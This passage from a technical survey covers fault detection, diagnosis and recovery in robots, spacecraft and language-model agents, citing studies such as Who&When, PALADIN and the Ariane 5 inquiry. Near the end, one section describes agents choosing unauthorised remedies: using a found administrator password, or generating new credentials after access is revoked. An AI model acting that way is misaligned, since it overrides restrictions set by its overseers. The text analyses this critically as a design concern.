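Testing by action gives this robot evidence that passive monitoring could not have provided. Four demonstrations are too few to show how often it would succeed, and the researchers did not consider intermittent faults. Like Stanley, the robot also has trouble with novel faults, because people drew most of the graph by hand and the robot needs the possible problems and their remedies in advance. It can diagnose new combinations of known faults, but it would have to classify a cracked lens as either "broken" or "obstructed".

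### What went wrong on Sentry's dives

Faults in real use are often less clear-cut than a covered camera. Sentry is an underwater vehicle that carries out scientific surveys of the deep sea, usually for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Its operators have written reports on more than 700 dives. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 of these reports, covering about 5,400 hours of operation.

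| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

The researchers call any departure from the plan a "failure event", which is closer to what engineers call a discrepancy. 43.1 per cent of dives had a failure event, but 94.6 per cent met their main objectives.

The causes fell into hardware, software, environment and human error. Hardware was the most common but did not account for a majority. A diagnostic program that considered only broken components would therefore have missed many causes, such as strong currents and incorrectly entered survey points.

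Most of the faults were also intermittent. For instance, software crashed and restarted by itself, or a navigation sensor briefly went out of range. The General Diagnostic Engine assumes that measured values stay the same, which would often have been false on Sentry.

On dive 510, a methane sensor on Sentry's recovery hook created so much uneven drag that the vehicle could not steer properly above 0.6 metres a second. The trouble came from how the sensor and the thrusters affected each other through the water, and the report does not suggest that either was broken. The solder had similarly caused trouble between working components. The crew dealt with the steering problem by limiting the speed of later surveys.

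These figures should be treated with some caution. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the reports and fully agreed on only 264 of 387 classifications. The researchers resolved the other 123 themselves. They also warn that written reports are often not enough to establish a cause. For example, a sensor that always stops halfway through a dive may appear to be failing from the pressure at depth when somebody has actually set it to switch off after a certain time. Telling these causes apart would normally require examining the vehicle while the fault was happening.

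### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

When a language-model agent fails a task, the transcript may contain dozens of steps. Researchers call the search for the step responsible *failure attribution*. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), the target is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Step accuracy* is the share of transcripts in which a method identifies exactly that step. When several agents work together, *agent accuracy* is the share in which it identifies the agent responsible, which is easier.

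Consistency-based diagnosis is hard to apply to these transcripts. M2 should always give 6 when it multiplies 2 by 3, but there may be many acceptable ways to take the fourth step of a research task. Without a description of correct behaviour for each step, a program can't calculate conflict sets, so most methods use another language model to judge the transcript.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of this, the Who&When benchmark. It contains failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, each labelled with the agent and step responsible. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and only 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

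Results have improved since then but are still poor. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a method in which a model works through each transcript step by step. The method found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of the benchmark's 184 transcripts, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. *ReCast* (2026) tested the same method with three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on Who&When and another benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 11 to 32 per cent.

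Coming within three steps of the correct answer is more useful in a long transcript than in a short one. An engineer who has to read only seven steps out of 100 has saved a lot of work. In a ten-step transcript, always guessing step 5 would come within three steps of seven of the ten possible answers.

### Checking against a list of failure types

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, tried to supply some of the missing description of correct behaviour. Their program, AgentScope, turns a transcript into a graph of steps and checks it for ten types of failure, such as repeating a step without reason or choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. A language model makes many of these checks. AgentScope keeps every failure it finds as a candidate, then selects the one that best explains the outcome.

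They tested it on the two parts of Who&When and on their own benchmark, AgentErrata. The table gives step accuracy in per cent when the program had no access to the task's correct solution.

| Model and method | Who&When, automatically built agents | Who&When, hand-built agents | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.1 | 17.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o, AgentScope | 28.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 |
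| GPT-5.1, step by step | 25.4 | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, AgentScope | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step | 34.1 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentScope | 36.5 | 25.9 | 35.0 |

AgentScope did far better on AgentErrata, but the benchmark favours it. The researchers made the 303 transcripts by inserting failures into successful runs, using the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, so its list covered every type of failure in the benchmark. On Who&When, where the failures occurred naturally, it had a clear advantage with GPT-4o but none with GPT-5.1.

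AgentScope also identifies the type of failure. It was right in 42 to 46 per cent of AgentErrata transcripts, compared with 18 to 21 per cent for a model that read the whole transcript at once. A result counted as right if any of the types it listed was correct, so these figures somewhat overstate accuracy.

Part of the low accuracy may come from disagreement about what counts as the cause. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, but a capable agent may correct an early mistake and fail for another reason. AgentScope looks for the mistake that most affected the outcome. With GPT-5.1, it often chose a later step than the labelled one in the same chain of errors, such as the agent submitting a wrong answer without checking it. The benchmark counts this choice as wrong, although it might be more useful to an engineer who wanted to add a final check.

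The models in these tests were not the strongest available in late 2026, so a stronger one might do better, though Bi and colleagues found no steady improvement from using a more capable model. A program could also be trained specially for the job, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that this has generally required people to label the wrong step in each example.

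### Testing a proposed cause on new tasks

A plausible account of one transcript may be wrong, and rereading the transcript may not reveal the error. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such accounts by giving the agent new tasks, much as the Fetch robot tested its arm.

Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report. One explanation is that it tends to stop once it has an answer, even when the task requires a file. ProbeAgent tests this explanation by building *sibling tasks* that also require a file but differ in other ways, such as using a database instead of a spreadsheet. If the agent again stops without saving, that supports the explanation.

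The researchers tested 22 combinations of models and supporting software. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached the stage of sibling tests:

| Result | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling task | 48 | 40.3% |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three sibling tasks were available | 25 | 21.0% |

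Excluding the last group, only 20 of 94 explanations (about 21 per cent) identified an error that recurred in at least two-thirds of the sibling tasks. The other explanations could still be true. An agent might make a mistake because of something peculiar to one spreadsheet, and that mistake would not recur in the sibling tasks. But changing the agent's design to prevent it might bring little benefit elsewhere.

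Some apparent failures came from the tests themselves. In 255 of 1,451 rounds of building tasks, a reviewing program found that the checker imposed a requirement missing from the instructions, so an agent could have done everything it was told and still failed. As in the example of the van with the wrong tyre size, the discrepancy came from the standard. Huang and colleagues removed such tasks before testing, but an engineer investigating a single failure in ordinary use may not think to check whether the standard is wrong.

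Recurrence is good evidence that an agent has a habit, but weaker evidence of what triggers it. Every sibling task keeps the suspected trigger, so an agent that stops early on all kinds of tasks would also produce the expected result. A stronger test would include tasks that don't require a file, to see whether the agent still stops early.

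## Choosing a remedy

The Fetch robot misdiagnosed its covered laser scanner but still chose a suitable remedy. A wrong diagnosis does harm mainly when it leads to a worse remedy. The harm depends on the resources each remedy uses and what happens when the remedy doesn't fit the cause.

### From ignoring a problem to stopping

The delivery van could respond to a discrepancy in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most drastic:

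| Remedy | What the van might do | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Carry on despite mud in a lane it won't use | The discrepancy is harmless or a false alarm |
| Retry | Ask again whether the gate is unlocked after a radio reply gets lost | The fault is brief |
| Switch to a spare | Use the wheel counter instead of the satellite receiver | A part has failed and a substitute works |
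| Replan | Take another road when a bridge is closed | The plan no longer works but the goal still makes sense |
| Relearn | Measure how far it travels per turn of its new tyres | The model is out of date |
| Ask for help | Call the depot | The van can't find the cause or can't repair it |
| Stop | Park | Carrying on could do harm |

The order varies. Stopping is easy for a van beside a kerb but impossible for an aircraft in mid-air, and relearning can take seconds or weeks. A system can also combine remedies. The Fetch robot stopped using its scanner and drove more slowly. Engineers call this *graceful degradation*, which means providing a reduced service instead of none.

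### The expected cost of a remedy

Suppose a robot detects a discrepancy, and its diagnosis leaves three possible causes. There is a 70 per cent chance of a *transient* fault, which is one that doesn't last, a 20 per cent chance of a failed sensor, and a 10 per cent chance that the robot's model is wrong. The robot has three remedies:

- A retry costs 1 and cures only a transient fault.
- Switching to a spare sensor costs 5 and cures only a failed sensor.
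- Calling a human costs 20 and cures all three.

The expected cost of trying them in that order is the cost of each remedy multiplied by the probability that the robot will need it:

1 + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 20) = 4.5

Calling the human at once would cost 20, and switching sensors before retrying would cost 7.8 on average. Retrying first is best because its cost is low and it usually works. If the retry fails, the fault wasn't transient, and the probability of a failed sensor rises from 20 to 67 per cent, so the robot should try the spare sensor next.

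Suppose that a retry under a wrong model does damage worth 200. For example, the robot's model may have the wrong arm length, so the robot hits an expensive instrument when it repeats the movement. The damage adds 0.1 × 200 = 20 to the average cost, raising it to 24.5, so calling the human at once is cheaper. The robot should retry first only if the damage is less than 155, or if the probability of a wrong model is below about 8 per cent (with the other two causes in the same proportion as before).

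The same figures give the value of a diagnosis. A robot that always knew the cause would have an average loss of 3.7. If retries do no damage, knowing the cause reduces the average loss by only 0.8, so the robot might as well try the remedies in turn. If a retry can do damage counted as a loss of 200, knowing the cause reduces the average loss by 16.3, and a test could be worthwhile even if it adds a fairly large loss of its own.

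The calculation is unreliable for rare faults because nobody has reliable probabilities for them, and it leaves out any cause that is not on the robot's list.

### Ignoring a change, adjusting or starting again

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, compared remedies for a learned policy that had gone out of date. They used the eight-by-eight grid described earlier, with rewards in two opposite corners. The program used *Q-learning*, which stores a value Q(s, a) for taking each action a in each square s, and corrects that value after every move:

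Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new square, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action b from there. The discount γ (0.9) makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and the program's estimate. The program changes its estimate by a fraction of that difference, set by the learning rate α (0.5). The program usually took the action with the highest value, but made a random move 5 per cent of the time.

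After 10,000 moves, the researchers switched the rewards. In one case, corners worth 10 and −10 swapped values. They tried 22 different switches, 20 times each, and measured performance over the next 10,000 moves as a fraction of the best possible average reward.

| Response to the switch | Average over 10,000 moves | Average over the last 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No special response | 0.530 | 0.60 |
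| Start again after three unexpected rewards in a row | 0.545 | not reported |
| Start again, with more sensitive detection | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Make 80% random moves for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Make 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Choose a response by the seriousness of the change | 0.567 | not reported |

The learner with no special response could still adapt, because Q-learning keeps correcting its values, but it did worse after bigger switches. Starting again helped after large switches and hurt after small ones. When corners worth 19 and 21 changed places, the old policy was still nearly right, and a learner that discarded it had to relearn the same things.

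The best learner scored each anomaly for seriousness and added up the scores of three anomalies before it acted. If the total exceeded 7, it started again. A corner that had given 10 and now gave −10 scored 4 points a visit, so two visits were enough to exceed this limit. A change from 21 to 19 scored only 1 point. Three such anomalies raised the chance of a random move by 30 percentage points, and this increase faded over 2,000 moves.

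That learner still misjudged some switches. If a corner changed from −10 to 10, the learner rarely detected the change because it avoided that corner. It could then treat a large change as a small one, and it sometimes did worse than the sensitive learner that always started again.

The overall gain was only 7 per cent, from 0.530 to 0.567. The researchers also set the scores and limits by hand for a small grid, so the results are weak evidence about other problems. The ranking also depends on the length of the run. The learner that made 80 per cent random moves did worst overall but best at the end. If it and the ordinary learner had continued at their final rates, it would have caught up in total reward after about 2,000 more moves.

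Anderson and colleagues also say that responding to anomalies is better than not responding only if the number of true detections multiplied by the average benefit of responding exceeds the number of false alarms multiplied by the average loss from an unnecessary response. In the invented example of the van's checks, 90 flagged deliveries had failed and 495 had not. Sending the van back after every flagged delivery would therefore be worthwhile only if the average benefit for a failed delivery were more than 5.5 times the average loss for a successful one.

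The same research group tried a more open-ended remedy, trial and error, in a program that controlled a tank in the computer game Bolo. The tank had to deal with pillboxes, which are small fortified gun posts, and the trials showed that firing on them worked. Trial and error is sensible in a game, where mistakes do little harm.

### A walking robot that does not diagnose its injury

Trial and error from scratch would take too long on a real robot. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes a method that did most of the work before the robot was damaged. A computer first produced a map of thousands of different behaviours, with a prediction of how well each would perform. The damaged robot then used the map to choose which behaviours to try. In less than two minutes, it found one that worked.

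Suppose a six-legged robot has a map that predicts a speed of 30 centimetres a second for its usual gait, 29 for a very similar gait, and 24 for one that puts little weight on the left middle leg. After that leg breaks, the robot tries its usual gait and reaches only 8 centimetres a second. The program also lowers its prediction for the similar gait, so the robot tries the third gait next. If that gives 22 centimetres a second, and the revised map predicts nothing much better, the robot can stop searching.

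The four-legged robot that revised its model of its own body had to infer what had happened to it, whereas Cully's robot only had to find out which movements still worked, without a diagnosis or a list of possible injuries. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), a forerunner of Cully's work, compares this approach to that of a patient, who can usually predict whether a movement will hurt but needs a doctor to find the cause of the pain.

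The robot can still try only the behaviours in the map, and if it had lost most of its legs, it might find none that worked. Trying behaviours also won't reveal that a loose screw will soon make the robot lose another leg, whereas a diagnosis might.

Another weakness is that the robot may move badly during its first trials after the damage. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) proposes choosing a normal gait that allows for possible damage. Such a gait may be slightly worse than the best one for an intact robot, but its performance drops less when a leg breaks, so the robot moves better until it has learned to compensate. The researchers tested their best gait on a real six-legged robot, but limited the possible damage to its two rear legs to reduce the number of trials.

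In many trial-and-error experiments, someone carries the robot back to its starting point after each trial, which is not possible in a collapsed building. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) removed that step in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*. Their robot learned while it continued its task, and it accounted for obstacles when choosing its next movement. It started with hundreds of behaviours from a simulation of the intact robot. The researchers report that, without human help, damaged robots recovered most of their ability to move.

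### The shutdown rule on Ariane 5

A remedy that suits one class of fault can be disastrous for another. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and the other running as a spare. If a unit's software raised an exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure, save some diagnostic data and shut down its processor. The main computer would then switch to the other unit.

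This was reasonable for random hardware failures. If each unit had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one flight in a million. But the fault was in software that both units ran.

The faulty code tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. The number had always stayed within that limit on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large.

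The spare unit shut down first. The active unit met the same problem about 0.05 seconds later and also shut down. It then sent diagnostic data that the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself. Neither unit could restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown was too difficult.

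The mildest remedy, ignoring the exception and continuing with the software's other work, would have been enough to give the rocket the data it needed. The calculation that failed was part of a procedure for aligning the unit before launch, and its result had no use after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that no longer applied.

The harm from shutting down a unit also depended on the other unit. If the other was still working, the harm was very small, but if it had already stopped, the rocket would be lost. A rule that let a unit shut down only while the other was running would probably have saved the flight, because the active unit would have kept sending data after the spare stopped.

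The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) lists a similar correction, that the processor should not shut down when it detects a fault. However, a unit with damaged hardware might then send wrong data that steers the rocket off course, so the main computer would need to check whether the data are plausible. It evidently had no effective check of that kind on flight 501, because it steered by a diagnostic message.

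### Matching the repair to the cause in language-model agents

Software that runs a language-model agent often has a single response to errors, which is to repeat the failed call. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) describe an *orchestrator*, the program that coordinates an agent's steps and tools, which infers the class of fault and chooses a repair to match:

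| Inferred fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| A tool times out or is unavailable | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool |
| A tool rejects the request's format | Correct the request |
| Information is out of date | Fetch it again or use another source |
| Two sources disagree | Check an independent source |
| The agent repeats itself without progress | Leave the loop and replan from an earlier point, or hand over to a person |

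The orchestrator prefers local, cheap repairs, and it checks the result after each one.

Babu and Agrawal tested it on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and seven kinds of injected fault. It completed 98.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 94.5 per cent for retrying, 93.8 per cent for making a whole new plan, and 70.1 per cent for a fixed sequence with no recovery. They also limited the number of repairs for each method and measured the percentage of tasks completed:

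| Method | One repair allowed | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 85.3 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| New plan | 88.2 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| Matched repair | 94.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

Matching the repair to the cause helped most when the orchestrator had only one chance. With five chances, the three methods performed almost equally well. This fits the cost example, in which diagnosis is worth little if wrong remedies are cheap. In a separate test, removing the part that inferred the cause lowered the success rate from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent.

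The simulation probably made retrying look more effective than it is. The random draw that decides whether a fault occurs depends partly on the attempt number, so a fault could disappear on the next try. Retrying alone completed 73.1 per cent of the tasks that involved out-of-date information, but a real database that is out of date will usually still be out of date a second later. The test also favoured the orchestrator, whose table of repairs covered every kind of fault that the researchers injected.

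The main experiment did not use a language model. When the researchers added a live model, on 15 tasks, all three methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs. This shows the orchestrator can work with a real model, but provides no evidence that it improves the success rate.

### Training a model to recover

An alternative is to train the language model itself to recover from failures. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) takes records of agents using tools, inserts failures such as timeouts and garbled replies, and has GPT-5 write the recoveries. It then trains several smaller models on about 50,000 of the resulting records, 80 per cent of which contain a failure. In use, the system also compares each failure with a catalogue of more than 55 examples and applies the repair for the closest match.

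According to the paper's summary, recovery rose from 23.75 to 89.86 per cent. The second figure is 89.68 in the results table, so two digits were probably swapped. The summary also describes the increase as a relative improvement of 66 per cent, but it is 66 percentage points, and the new rate is almost four times the old one.

That comparison makes the training look more effective than it was. The figure of 23.75 per cent is for Gemma, one of the models, with neither the training nor the catalogue. The table shows how Gemma did in other versions:

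| Version of Gemma | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| No special training or catalogue | 23.75% |
| PALADIN training, no catalogue | 61.4% |
| No PALADIN training, a critic that picks from listed repairs | 76.34% |
| PALADIN training and catalogue | 89.68% |

The catalogue of repairs therefore accounts for about 28 of the 66 points. An untrained model with the catalogue did better than a trained model without it. The fairest measure of the whole system's advantage is its 13-point lead over the critic, though the critic was the researchers' own version of an earlier method, and they limited how often it could use the catalogue.

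GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for training, simulated the tools and graded the answers, so a model may have scored well partly because it had learned to recover in GPT-5's style. Vuddanti and colleagues also report results for errors missing from the catalogue, but nearly all of these figures are identical to those in the main table, so it is hard to tell how well the system handles new errors. The experiment is reasonable evidence that practice with failures and a list of repairs both help a small model on this kind of test, but weaker evidence that they help with real tools.

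### Repairs that lead to more repairs

A repair can fail, or can itself cause a discrepancy that triggers another repair. In the grid experiment, the more sensitive learner sometimes threw out three or four policies in a single run. A learner that has just restarted performs badly for a while, and a detector that watches for bad performance may treat this as a new problem. The best learner avoided this by waiting 2,000 moves after each response before responding again, but it would also have ignored a real second change during that time.

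Retries need a limit too, because a program without one would retry for ever whenever the sensor or the model was at fault, which is 30 per cent of cases in the cost example. Suppose that a retry cures a transient fault only half the time. The probability that the fault is transient then falls from 70 to 54 per cent after one failed retry, and to about 7 per cent after five. If retrying does no damage and the robot does all its retrying before it tries anything else, the plan with the lowest average cost, 6.9, is to retry up to five times, then switch the sensor, and then call the human. Stopping after three retries raises the average cost to 7.8.

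Limits on attempts can also multiply. Suppose an agent, the tool it calls and the service behind that tool each make up to four attempts. If the database at the end of the chain is overloaded, one request from the agent can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database, which makes the overload worse. Programs often reduce this pressure with *exponential backoff*, doubling the wait after each failure. PALADIN's list of repairs recommends it for server errors, and recommends giving up and reporting the failure after three or four attempts.

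A shared budget is a more general solution. Babu and Agrawal's orchestrator has separate allowances for retries, new plans, substitute tools, time and cost. Failed repairs use up these allowances just as successful ones do, and when nothing is left, the orchestrator must offer a reduced service, hand over to a person or stop.

Some actions are dangerous to repeat even once. If an agent orders a replacement part and the shop's reply times out, the order may still have gone through, and a retry could buy a second part. For purchases, messages and changes to accounts, Babu and Agrawal recommend more cautious recovery. This could include checking that a repeated request will have no further effect or asking a person to confirm it.

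### Remedies the system is not allowed to use

The lowest-cost remedy may be unauthorised. Suppose the robot in the cost example could find an administrator's password and use it to reset everything, at a cost of 2. Retrying first and then using the password would cost 1.6 on average, compared with 4.5 for the permitted remedies. A program that considered only those costs would use the password. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some models built for long tasks had sometimes gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

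PALADIN's instructions show how easily a repair can cross this line. Under its table of errors, when a service refuses permission, the agent should stop, report the problem and not retry. But a longer set of example recoveries, under a heading that covers the same error, includes generating new credentials if the refusal continues. The error message may be the same whether the old credentials expired by accident or somebody revoked them to keep the agent out. Generating new ones is sensible in the first case, if the agent has authority to renew them, but in the second it defeats a deliberate restriction.

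A designer could add a large penalty to the expected cost of any remedy that breaks a restriction. The agent might still break the restriction if the task seemed valuable enough, or if it judged that the restriction probably didn't apply. Removing forbidden remedies from the list before the agent compares costs is safer, but somebody has to think of them all, and an agent that can write its own programs has far too many possible actions for that.

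The stricter alternative is to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. This rules out some good remedies that nobody foresaw. On STS-2, no procedure covered restarting a stopped fuel cell with its supply valves closed, so an agent limited to approved procedures could not have done it. But it could have proposed the restart to the flight controllers, who had about two hours between recognising the danger and applying the remedy.

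## Building detection, diagnosis and repair into a system

Designers who want a system to handle its own faults have to decide what to store in it beforehand and what to leave it to work out while it runs. Four designs make this choice differently:

| Design | Stored in advance | Worked out while running |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery block | A test of the result, and one or more spare programs | Whether a result passes, and so which program to use |
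| Spacecraft fault protection | Limits for sensor readings, and a response for each | Which limit a reading has crossed |
| Livingstone | A model of how each part behaves when it is working or broken | Which parts are probably broken, and which commands would get round them |
| Metacognitive loop | Expectations, and general types of failure and response | Which type of failure is likely, and which response to try next |

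### Recovery blocks

In *Fault tolerant computing systems*, Brian Randell (1981) says a fault-tolerant computer has four tasks: error detection, damage assessment, error recovery and fault treatment. The *recovery block*, a method he introduced in 1975, does all four for software.

Suppose a delivery company's program assigns each morning's parcels to vans. As a recovery block, it would work like this:

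1. The computer saves the current state of its data.
2. It runs the primary program, which looks for the shortest routes.
3. It applies an *acceptance test* to the result. Every parcel must be on exactly one van, and no van may be over its weight limit.
4. If the result fails the test, the computer restores the saved data and runs an alternate, such as an older program that sorts parcels by postcode. It then tests that result too.
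5. If every alternate fails, the block reports a failure to the larger program that contains it, which may have alternates of its own.

The acceptance test detects the error. Damage assessment simply assumes that everything the primary program changed is suspect, so recovery restores all of it. Switching to the alternate treats the fault, although the faulty program will run again the next morning.

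A recovery block can cope with a fault that no one foresaw because it doesn't require a diagnosis, but it works only if the acceptance test catches the error. Suppose the primary program produces a bad plan on one morning in 100 and the alternate, independently, on one in 50. With a perfect test, the company would be without a good plan on one morning in 5,000. If the test catches only 90 per cent of the primary program's bad plans, that rises to about one in 850. Even a perfect alternate would reduce it only to one in 1,000, so the company would do better to improve the test.

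Restoring the data also can't bring back a van that has already left. Programs that exchange messages face a further problem, which Randell (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, calls the *domino effect*. If the planning program goes back to its state at 6:00, it cancels a message it sent to the warehouse program at 6:05. The warehouse program then has to go back as well, which may cancel one of its own messages to the planner, and so on. The remedy is a *conversation*, in which a group of programs save their states together, exchange messages only with one another, and continue only when all of them have passed their tests.

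### Fault protection on spacecraft

A spacecraft often has to respond to a fault before anyone on Earth knows about it. Engineers therefore give it *fault detection, isolation and recovery*, usually as stored limits and responses. For example, if a temperature stays above its limit for several readings in a row, the spacecraft might switch to a spare heater controller. The fault checker for the astronauts' flying backpack was a prototype of this kind of program.

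A spacecraft's last resort is usually *safe mode*, in which it turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. Many spacecraft also have a timer that starts a similar response if no command arrives for several days. Such a timer could have saved the satellite that turned away from Earth and lost contact.

Stored responses are quick and easy to test, but each covers only the situations its designers considered. Safe mode covers more situations because it doesn't depend on the cause of the fault, but it isn't always safe. A spacecraft that entered safe mode and shut down its engine during the burn meant to put it into orbit would fly past the planet, so engineers often change the rules for such manoeuvres.

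### Livingstone and the Remote Agent experiment

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote a program called Livingstone to replace some of these stored responses with reasoning. One of them, Brian Williams, had helped create the General Diagnostic Engine.

Livingstone gives each component several *modes*. A valve can be open, shut, stuck open or stuck shut, and the model describes how it behaves in each mode and how likely it is to fail. When the readings contradict the currently assumed modes, Livingstone searches for the most probable set of modes that explains the readings. It then looks for the best commands that would still give the spacecraft the configuration it needs. An engineer can therefore describe each valve once instead of writing a response for every combination of broken valves.

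In May 1999 Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. Livingstone was part of a larger program, Remote Agent, which also had a planner and an *executive* that carried out the plans. The team simulated several faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, ignored a sensor that gave false information, and, when a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft without it.

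These tests showed that model-based diagnosis could run aboard a spacecraft and choose sensible repairs. They are weak evidence of how the system would handle unanticipated events, because they covered only a few faults, which the engineers chose in advance.

The experiment also produced an unplanned fault. On the second day, Remote Agent did not turn off the probe's ion engine when it should have, and the ground team noticed and stopped the run. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other, which programmers call a *deadlock*. It could happen only if events occurred in a particular order, which had not come up in ground tests. Before the flight, other NASA researchers had found a similar error in a different part of the executive. Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock because its model described the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own software. The team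 completed the remaining tests in a shorter run a few days later.

### The metacognitive loop

*Metacognition* is reasoning about one's own reasoning. The *metacognitive loop*, developed by Don Perlis, Michael Anderson and colleagues, is a module that monitors another program, the *host*. It repeats three steps: noting a broken expectation, assessing what might have caused it, and guiding a response.

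The module has an *ontology* for each step, which here means a network of linked concepts. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues explain how the three ontologies work together when a reward goes missing. The host is the Q-learning program that moves around a grid. When it enters a square where it has found a reward before, it expects to receive the reward, and it expects one position reading to fall by one and another to stay the same.

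1. **Note.** The position readings are as expected, but there is no reward. In the *indications* ontology, the broken expectation activates the general concepts "reward" and "unchanged", which together activate "reward not received".
2. **Assess.** Links lead from there to two concepts in the *failures* ontology, "sensor failure" and "model error". Each has more specific versions. One kind of model error is "predictive model failure", which for this host means that its stored values of actions no longer fit the grid.
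3. **Guide.** That failure is linked to "modify predictive models" in the *responses* ontology. The module follows the links to more specific responses until it reaches something the host can do, such as resetting all its learned values.

The host then starts learning again while the module monitors it. If no more expectations are broken, the module treats the problem as solved. If the trouble continues, the module lowers its confidence in the response and in the concepts that led to it, adds the new evidence, and tries the next response, such as raising the learning rate.

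The designer of each host supplies the two ends of this chain, the expectations and the list of things the module can change. The concepts in between are meant to work for any host.

A later version of the module, described by Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, calculates a probability for each failure and chooses the response with the highest expected utility. Suppose a repair is worth 100, and the missing reward is due to a faulty sensor with a probability of 30 per cent and to an outdated model with a probability of 70 per cent. Recalibrating the sensor costs 5 and always cures a faulty sensor. Resetting the learned values costs 30 and cures an outdated model nine times out of ten. The expected utilities are:

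- recalibrate: (0.3 × 100) − 5 = 25
- reset: (0.7 × 0.9 × 100) − 30 = 33

The module would therefore reset the values first. But if it can try the other response afterwards, resetting first costs 31.9 on average, while recalibrating first costs 26 and has the same chance of success. So choosing the best single response at each step does not always produce the best plan.

### What the general version was shown to do

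Schmill and colleagues also describe how the same ontologies would apply to two different hosts. One is the program that plays the tank game Bolo, which expects its tank to survive and detects that a pillbox has destroyed it. The other is ALFRED, which controls a simulated railway through instructions in English. A user asks ALFRED to send "the Boston train" to New York, sees the wrong train leave, says "No", and repeats the request. ALFRED then has two contradictory records of what the user wants.

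The destroyed tank and the contradiction both activate "unanticipated state change" and lead to the conclusion that some model is wrong. In ALFRED's case, the module first deletes the older record. This removes the contradiction but not its cause, so the contradiction returns when the user asks again. The module then tries the other explanation, that ALFRED's procedure is wrong. ALFRED drops its assumption that any train in Boston will do and picks a different train, whereas the original railway program would have kept sending the same one.

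These are worked examples, not measurements, and Schmill and colleagues say the ontologies were still under development. The measured gains, including those in the reward-switch experiment, came from earlier versions of the loop, which programmers had built into their hosts and given detailed knowledge of how each host worked.

In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues nevertheless cite these pilot studies as preliminary evidence that the design works across different domains and kinds of anomaly. The studies suggest that the three steps are useful for a learner, a game player and a dialogue program, but don't show that one module could serve all three without being rebuilt each time.

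### Whether general responses only restate the problem

Haidarian and colleagues raise the objection that a module with expectations and responses for every situation would need the common sense that brittle programs lack. They answer that a few strategies work almost everywhere, such as trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment, making small random changes, starting training, ignoring the problem or giving up. People use these strategies all the time, and a programmer can write them down. The researchers also claim that, at some level of abstraction, systems fail in only a modest number of ways, so a finite list can cover nearly all of them.

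The answer works well for the robot car at the fence, because small random movements might have freed it. On STS-2, random changes to the flooded fuel cell would have been reckless, because making it safe required knowledge of chemistry and plumbing. "Ask for help" would have applied, but the helpers would have needed that same knowledge.

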